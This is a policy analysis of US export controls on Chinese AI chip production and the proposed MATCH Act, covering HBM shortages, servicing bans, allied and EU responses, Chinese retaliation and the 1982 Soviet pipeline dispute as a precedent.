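Several US rules affect Chinese AI chips at once. Equipment controls limit what SMIC and CXMT can make. Other rules stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, stop Samsung from selling it HBM, and restrict sales of finished Nvidia chips. Epoch helps separate their effects by comparing Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory | Combined lead |
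|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

In 2026 the shortage of HBM accounts for most of the gap. SMIC probably has enough capacity to make many more processors, so Huawei could use the extra memory if Samsung were free to sell it. The ban on HBM sales therefore currently limits Chinese output more than the controls on fabrication equipment do, but the equipment controls may reinforce the ban by slowing CXMT's efforts to replace the imports.

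Epoch forecasts that by 2028 weaker processors will account for nearly as much of the gap as scarce memory. The processors are weaker in large part because SMIC lacks EUV. The forecast is sensitive to Nvidia's plans. Epoch assumes Nvidia's main 2028 chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports gave it about a terabyte, which would reduce Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to a little over twofold.

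Controls on finished chips could matter more than all of this. McGuire calculated the effect of selling China 3 million H200s in a year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those sales would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Nvidia's chief executive has said, however, that the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". The loss of Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese companies short of computing power, but it also guarantees customers for Huawei.

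The effect of allied rules is the hardest to isolate. The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines has clearly had the largest effect, although the Dutch acted under American pressure. The broader Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 came too late to affect the older imported machines used for N+3. Their effect should appear instead in how far SMIC and its partners fall short of 100,000 advanced wafers a month.

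Hybrid bonding offers a rough comparison, because Epoch lists the main machines for it as uncontrolled. China's share of sales at BESI, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Not all of those sales were hybrid bonders, and demand was growing anyway, but Chinese buyers clearly had no trouble getting machines that none of the allies restricted. Epoch also lists Tokyo Electron's machines for etching the vertical connections in HBM as uncontrolled, although Japan has required licences for at least some such machines since May 2025.

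CXMT will be a better test. It uses American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and AI Frontiers reports that Japanese lobbying on Tokyo Electron's behalf helped keep CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024. An analysis it cites concluded that CXMT had bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. If CXMT's HBM capacity still reaches 100,000 wafers a month in 2028, either allied suppliers will have kept selling to it or Chinese toolmakers will have replaced them, and its purchase records would show which.

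## The US attempt to make allies match its controls

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill before the US Congress. It would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to restrict sales to China as tightly as the United States does. If a country missed the deadline, the US government would have to apply its own rules to that country's machines. Japan and the Netherlands could then lose their exemptions from the US equipment rules.

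On 8 December 2026, the House and Senate released separate drafts of the annual defence bill with identical MATCH Act language (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*). As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on its draft. A House vote was possible that week, after which the bill would still need Senate approval and the president's signature.

### How the bill changed

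Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Senators from both parties introduced the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced Baumgartner's text with a milder version of his own, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). After one further change, it approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the House defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

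| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee substitute, 22 April | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
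| Equipment singled out | Immersion DUV; some etching and deposition machines | Much the same | Parts for officials to review, such as light sources and optics | Immersion DUV; some bonding machines |

The last column relies on press accounts, mainly Stan and Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). McGuire, the former White House official who has argued for stricter controls, told Reuters that Congress had softened the original bill, but that the softened version would still keep US technology out of several advanced tools that companies may now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

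The bonding machines may matter as much as the lithography machines that dominate the public debate. The December text covers advanced hybrid bonders and thermocompression bonders, which use heat and pressure to join the layers of an HBM stack. HBM is currently the main limit on Chinese AI chip production, and Chinese buyers have had little trouble getting hybrid bonders. Controlling bonders would also affect more countries. The April bills define an "allied supplier country" as any friendly country that makes covered equipment. If the December text does the same, South Korea, home of the bonder maker Hanmi, would probably have to match the US rules too.

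### From enactment to enforcement

The House bill of 2 April sets out this sequence:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the facilities that the law covers.
2. American diplomats ask each supplier country for two kinds of control. One blocks covered equipment from going to almost any buyer in China. The other blocks supplies and servicing of nearly every kind at covered facilities.
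3. After 150 days, officials certify to Congress that all supplier countries have complied, or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. The US government extends its controls to machines from the countries it has named. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict the American components they need.
5. If an ally later adopts matching controls, officials can lift the American ones. They must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

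The law would expire after five years. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension. The committee's version would have given them until 16 October.

A longer deadline gives Chinese factories more time to stockpile. China bought 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024. At that rate, it would buy another 37 in 150 days, or 74 in 300. Dutch licensing has probably lowered the rate since then, but stockpiling remains a risk, and officials who extend the deadline must tell Congress what they have done to prevent it. But 150 days is very short. Japan and the Netherlands took about half a year to bring their 2023 rules into force, even after they had agreed to act.

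Under the House bill, one country's refusal could also affect the others. If only the Netherlands missed the deadline, the new export controls would apply to Dutch machines but not Japanese ones. The servicing rule has no such limit, so Japanese companies, like Dutch ones, would need US licences to repair their machines at covered factories. The Senate bill treats each country separately, so a government that complied would protect its own companies.

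All the main versions exempt some foreign-owned plants in China. Under the December text, the new countrywide equipment controls do not apply to a plant that already exists when the law takes effect, as long as its owner and ultimate parent are headquartered outside China and other countries of concern. Busan Ilbo expects this to protect the existing factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The zero content threshold

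The House bill's controls on covered facilities apply to every "applicable item", including any foreign-made product with more than zero per cent controlled US content and any product containing a chip presumably made with US technology or equipment. The Senate bill omits the word "controlled", so it could cover a foreign-made product that contains an ordinary American screw.

BIS already uses similar tests for the chipmaking equipment in its December 2024 rules. The bill would end a country's exemption if it didn't comply, and would cover far more than chipmaking machines. For example, it would cover a German pump or a Japanese laboratory instrument that contained a chip that met the test.

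In the earlier example, the Japanese machine contains controlled US parts worth 5 per cent of its price. Its maker can now sell it to a factory with a footnote 5 listing without a US licence under that rule. The House bill would prohibit the sale if Japan had not matched the American controls and the factory counted as a covered facility.

The committee's version also requires BIS to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining their obligations and the penalties for breaking the rules, which makes it harder for companies to plead ignorance. It forbids any extension that would harm the "technology leadership" of American companies relative to allied ones. This gives foreign governments some reason to suspect commercial motives as well as security ones.

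### Testers and test houses

None of the April bills names ordinary digital testers. Under the House bill, equipment under 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 is presumed to be covered, but the bill leaves out 3B992, where most testers for AI chips belong.

Officials might still have to include digital testers, because the House bill also covers any chipmaking equipment that no country of concern produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Chinese companies supply only about 5 per cent of the SoC testers China buys, and their machines trail Advantest's. The Senate bill sets the volume threshold at 75 per cent of demand from all countries of concern. Chinese production of SoC and memory testers is far below that threshold, but Chinese analogue testers have more than 85 per cent of the home market and might exceed it.

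| Version | Ordinary digital testers sold to any Chinese buyer | Digital testers sold to a covered facility |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | Not presumed covered, but officials could add them | Blocked |
| Senate bill, 13 April | Not named, but officials could add them | Blocked |
| Committee substitute, 22 April | Not among the examples for review, but officials could add them | Presumption of denial |
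| Defence bill, 8 December | Not among the equipment named in press reports | Not reported |

The House bill covers plants in China "engaged in the production" of advanced-node chips. Whether that includes an independent test house depends on what counts as "production". The bill uses the EAR's definition of an advanced-node chip but does not specify whether BIS's exclusion for back-end testing also applies.

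A test house could also be covered because of its business relationships. The House bill includes any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker. If testing counts as manufacturing, a plant that sorts dies for Huawei would be covered. A test house that has a joint development agreement with a Chinese tester maker might be covered too. The Senate bill omits "manufacturing at the direction of", so a test house that only did contract work for Huawei would be less likely to be covered.

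A fully independent test house would therefore probably stay outside the controls on facilities unless BIS interpreted "production" broadly. It could keep buying Advantest testers and using them on chips from a factory that could not buy them itself. Congress could close this gap by stating that testing advanced-node chips counts as production.

The bill might do more to limit China's own production of testers. Both April bills treat Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment as covered facilities. If BIS counted tester makers among them, Huafeng and Changchuan could lose legal access to nearly all the imported chips they depend on, including many that current rules do not control.

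### Has persuasion stopped working?

Supporters of compulsion argue that allies will not voluntarily tighten their controls any further. Since 2023, Japan and the Netherlands have neither created an equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese chip companies nor barred their engineers from working at advanced Chinese factories. Washington has wanted both changes for years, and each delay gives Chinese companies more time to buy machines.

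But the allies have kept tightening their controls, as their nearly identical inspection rules of 2025 show. BIS has also been short of experienced negotiators, so it is hard to tell how much more the allies would have conceded to a better-staffed effort.

American chip sales to China also weaken the US case. Washington is asking ASML to give up sales of older lithography machines to China while it allows Nvidia to apply for licences to sell H200s there. The December bill would partly fix this inconsistency by denying licences for the most powerful AI chips for at least 18 months. But exporters could still send China less powerful controlled chips, up to half the quantity they supply to American customers. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why Dutch companies should give up more sales than American ones.

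### Could China replace the machines?

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips", and that it probably won't be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). He is right that China will probably need years to replace ASML's best immersion machines, but Chinese factories already own many of those machines and use them to make chips. A ban on new sales would limit how fast the factories could expand. If CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years, the ban might not affect them much until around 2029.

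China could more easily replace etching and deposition equipment, where its own suppliers are stronger, and the controls would gradually guarantee those suppliers more customers. A ban would probably serve its supporters' aims best if it concentrated on immersion lithography and on foreign parts that Chinese toolmakers cannot yet make.

### What a servicing ban would do

A servicing ban could affect machines that China already owns. Under the April House and Senate bills, servicing includes installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. McGuire told Congress in 2025 that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

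How quickly output would fall depends on how many machines became unusable each year:

machines still working = machines at the start × (1 − share lost each year)^years

The table starts with 100 machines and uses three illustrative rates.

| Share lost each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 | 91 | 86 |
| 10% | 90 | 73 | 59 |
| 30% | 70 | 34 | 17 |

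The ban would be a nuisance if China lost 3 per cent of its immersion machines in the first year, but it would probably be the most powerful part of the law if China lost 30 per cent. If China had 200 machines and lost 10 per cent of them, it would need 20 replacements. Aishengna plans to build that many in 2027, though its machines may be slower and less accurate.

The best evidence on how quickly chipmaking equipment is likely to deteriorate without the manufacturer's servicing comes from American machines. SMIC introduced its N+3 process after US rules had largely ended American servicing at advanced Chinese factories. Its American etching, deposition and inspection equipment evidently still works, though the loss of servicing may have raised costs and lowered yields.

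Lithography could be more vulnerable, because so few companies make the light sources and optics. Factories could hire ASML's local engineers, but even experienced engineers could make only some repairs without replacement lasers. A ban on parts and software would therefore probably do more damage than a ban on labour alone, although factories would strip some machines for parts, buy others second-hand and order substitutes from Chinese suppliers.

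Enforcement would be hard too. The committee's version suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that forbids people to service an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported illegally. But ASML exported most of its machines in China lawfully. BIS would need another legal basis, or a much broader reading of the prohibition, to stop ASML's Chinese staff from repairing them.

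ASML's engineers can see where its machines are and roughly how heavily Chinese factories use them. If a ban made the engineers leave, allied suppliers and governments would learn less about Chinese production, and Chinese factories would have more reason to help domestic suppliers improve.

### Would allied companies obey?

ASML would probably obey the US rules if the Dutch government let it. If it defied them, it could lose access to Cymer's light sources. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). That is 15 to 21 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Morningstar expected ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand was strong.

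Companies have complied with similar US rules before. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in 2020, after BIS extended its jurisdiction to chips made abroad with American equipment. Tokyo Electron and Advantest could also lose American suppliers or customers if they didn't comply. Smaller suppliers that depend on Chinese customers might be more willing to risk violating the rules.

Getting governments to comply would be harder. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, and said that Europe must decide its own economic future. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. He had already argued against it there in June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby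 against the MATCH Act* (2026) suggests that the campaign may have come too late.

The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, has also argued that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage. His argument is only partly convincing because, although the machines at issue are old by ASML's standards, SMIC uses similar ones to make China's most advanced processors.

Japan is more likely to seek exceptions for its companies than to confront Washington openly. The House bill would undo much of Japan's reported success in keeping CXMT off the Entity List, because it covers CXMT's facilities and would block Japanese supplies to them unless Japan did so itself. Japan also depends on the United States for its defence, so it has a lot to lose from a long dispute.

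### What the EU could do

The Dutch cabinet is now opposing the US law at the EU level, and other European governments support Jetten, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. The EU has two legal tools designed for disputes like this one.

The EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list. It would apply to the MATCH Act only if the EU added the act to that list, and ASML would then have to break either European or American law. Experience suggests that many companies would obey US law. The EU updated the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from renewed US sanctions, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

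The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead. It applies when a country uses trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into a particular policy choice. The MATCH Act fits this description closely, because it threatens new restrictions unless allied governments adopt specific rules. The EU could respond with tariffs or limits on American companies' access to public contracts. But the Commission normally has four months to examine a case, and member states then need eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. The EU also has to try negotiation before retaliating. To act within 150 days, it would have to start early, which it could do because the instrument also covers threats.

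European governments would also have to consider that a trade war with the United States could do far more damage to their economies than ASML's lost Chinese sales. Threatening countermeasures might help them win a longer deadline or a shorter equipment list, even if they never imposed them.

### Chinese retaliation

Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to put them in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Stan, ASML told Dutch members of parliament that new restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

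China has shown that it can pressure individual US allies. In January 2026, it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and to other buyers that might strengthen it. In February, it placed 20 Japanese companies and institutions on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list. China took these measures after remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, not in response to chip controls. But it could use the same powers against companies that stopped supplying its chip factories.

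The Netherlands had a similar experience in autumn 2025, when its government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

Retaliation could also affect servicing directly. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. ASML's Chinese subsidiary might therefore break Chinese law by refusing a repair that American law prohibited. China would have to weigh harsh penalties against the risk of driving out foreign suppliers whose machines it still needs.

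### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States tried something similar in 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry natural gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extended ban applied even to contracts they had already signed.

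European governments resisted. France ordered companies to deliver, and Britain used a law that let ministers forbid compliance with foreign trade measures. The United States responded by cutting several European companies off from American oil and gas equipment. A court in The Hague then ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, to fulfil its contract despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them, and the pipeline began carrying gas to western Europe in 1984.

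Like the 1982 sanctions, the MATCH Act would claim power over foreign companies because of their links to US technology, and its servicing rules could interfere with existing contracts. American policy looked inconsistent in 1982 too, because Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. European leaders could point to American farmers' sales, as Dutch ministers can now point to Nvidia's.

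But the United States has more leverage over chipmaking equipment than it had over the pipeline. Europeans already had some of the American turbine parts they needed, and a French company could make more under licence. ASML, by contrast, needs a continuing supply of light sources and other American parts, and its largest customers outside China also depend on US technology. European companies in 1982 were also trying to complete large orders during a recession, whereas ASML has customers elsewhere waiting for machines.

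The dispute did produce some cooperation. Reagan lifted the sanctions after allied governments agreed to study tighter trade policies, although France denied being part of any bargain. COCOM later strengthened its controls. The pipeline case suggests that allies will concede more in a joint agreement than in response to an order, and that a government may defend its legal authority even when its companies would rather comply.

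### Inducements and shared licensing

The Senate bill itself states that the "best and most sustainable path to alignment" is an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives". Congress also seems more united on cooperating with allies than on compelling them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8, and on the same day backed a separate bill on international coordination of chip supply chains by 44 to 0.

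The United States could offer tariff relief, research funding or orders from new American chip factories. It could also promise help, such as shared supplies of rare earths, if China retaliated. Compensation might cost less than the full value of the lost Chinese sales. If ASML lost €6 billion of Chinese sales but sold 80 per cent of those machines elsewhere, it would still lose €1.2 billion in sales a year. That is less than a quarter of the lower Morningstar estimate, and the lost profit would be smaller still.

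Allies could accept these benefits and then approve too many licences, because Japan and the Netherlands reveal little about individual decisions. Shared licensing would reduce that risk. The governments would agree on a confidential list of Chinese factories and tell one another about applications and refusals. If Washington refused to let Lam Research supply an etching machine, Japan would consult Washington before letting Tokyo Electron supply a similar one. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group already follow such "no-undercut" policies.

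This would fit Dutch law better than a ban on named companies, since officials can already judge each application for a listed machine on its merits. The Netherlands would still have to add more equipment to its list, because officials can refuse a licence only for equipment that requires one. Servicing could work the same way. Governments might grant licences for parts and software to factories that make older chips, require reports on how those factories use their machines, and refuse supplies to factories that make processors for Huawei.

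Japan and the United States could try shared licensing with chip testers first, because that would not require Dutch agreement. They could also compare their records of where the testers are. For lithography, the Netherlands would have to join from the start.

Washington could negotiate first and set a deadline only if needed. An explicit threat may get governments to negotiate sooner, and the MATCH Act's power to reimpose controls would discourage them from weakening their rules later. However, the December text gives diplomats only 150 days, so any serious offer of inducements or shared licensing would need to be ready soon after the law took effect.
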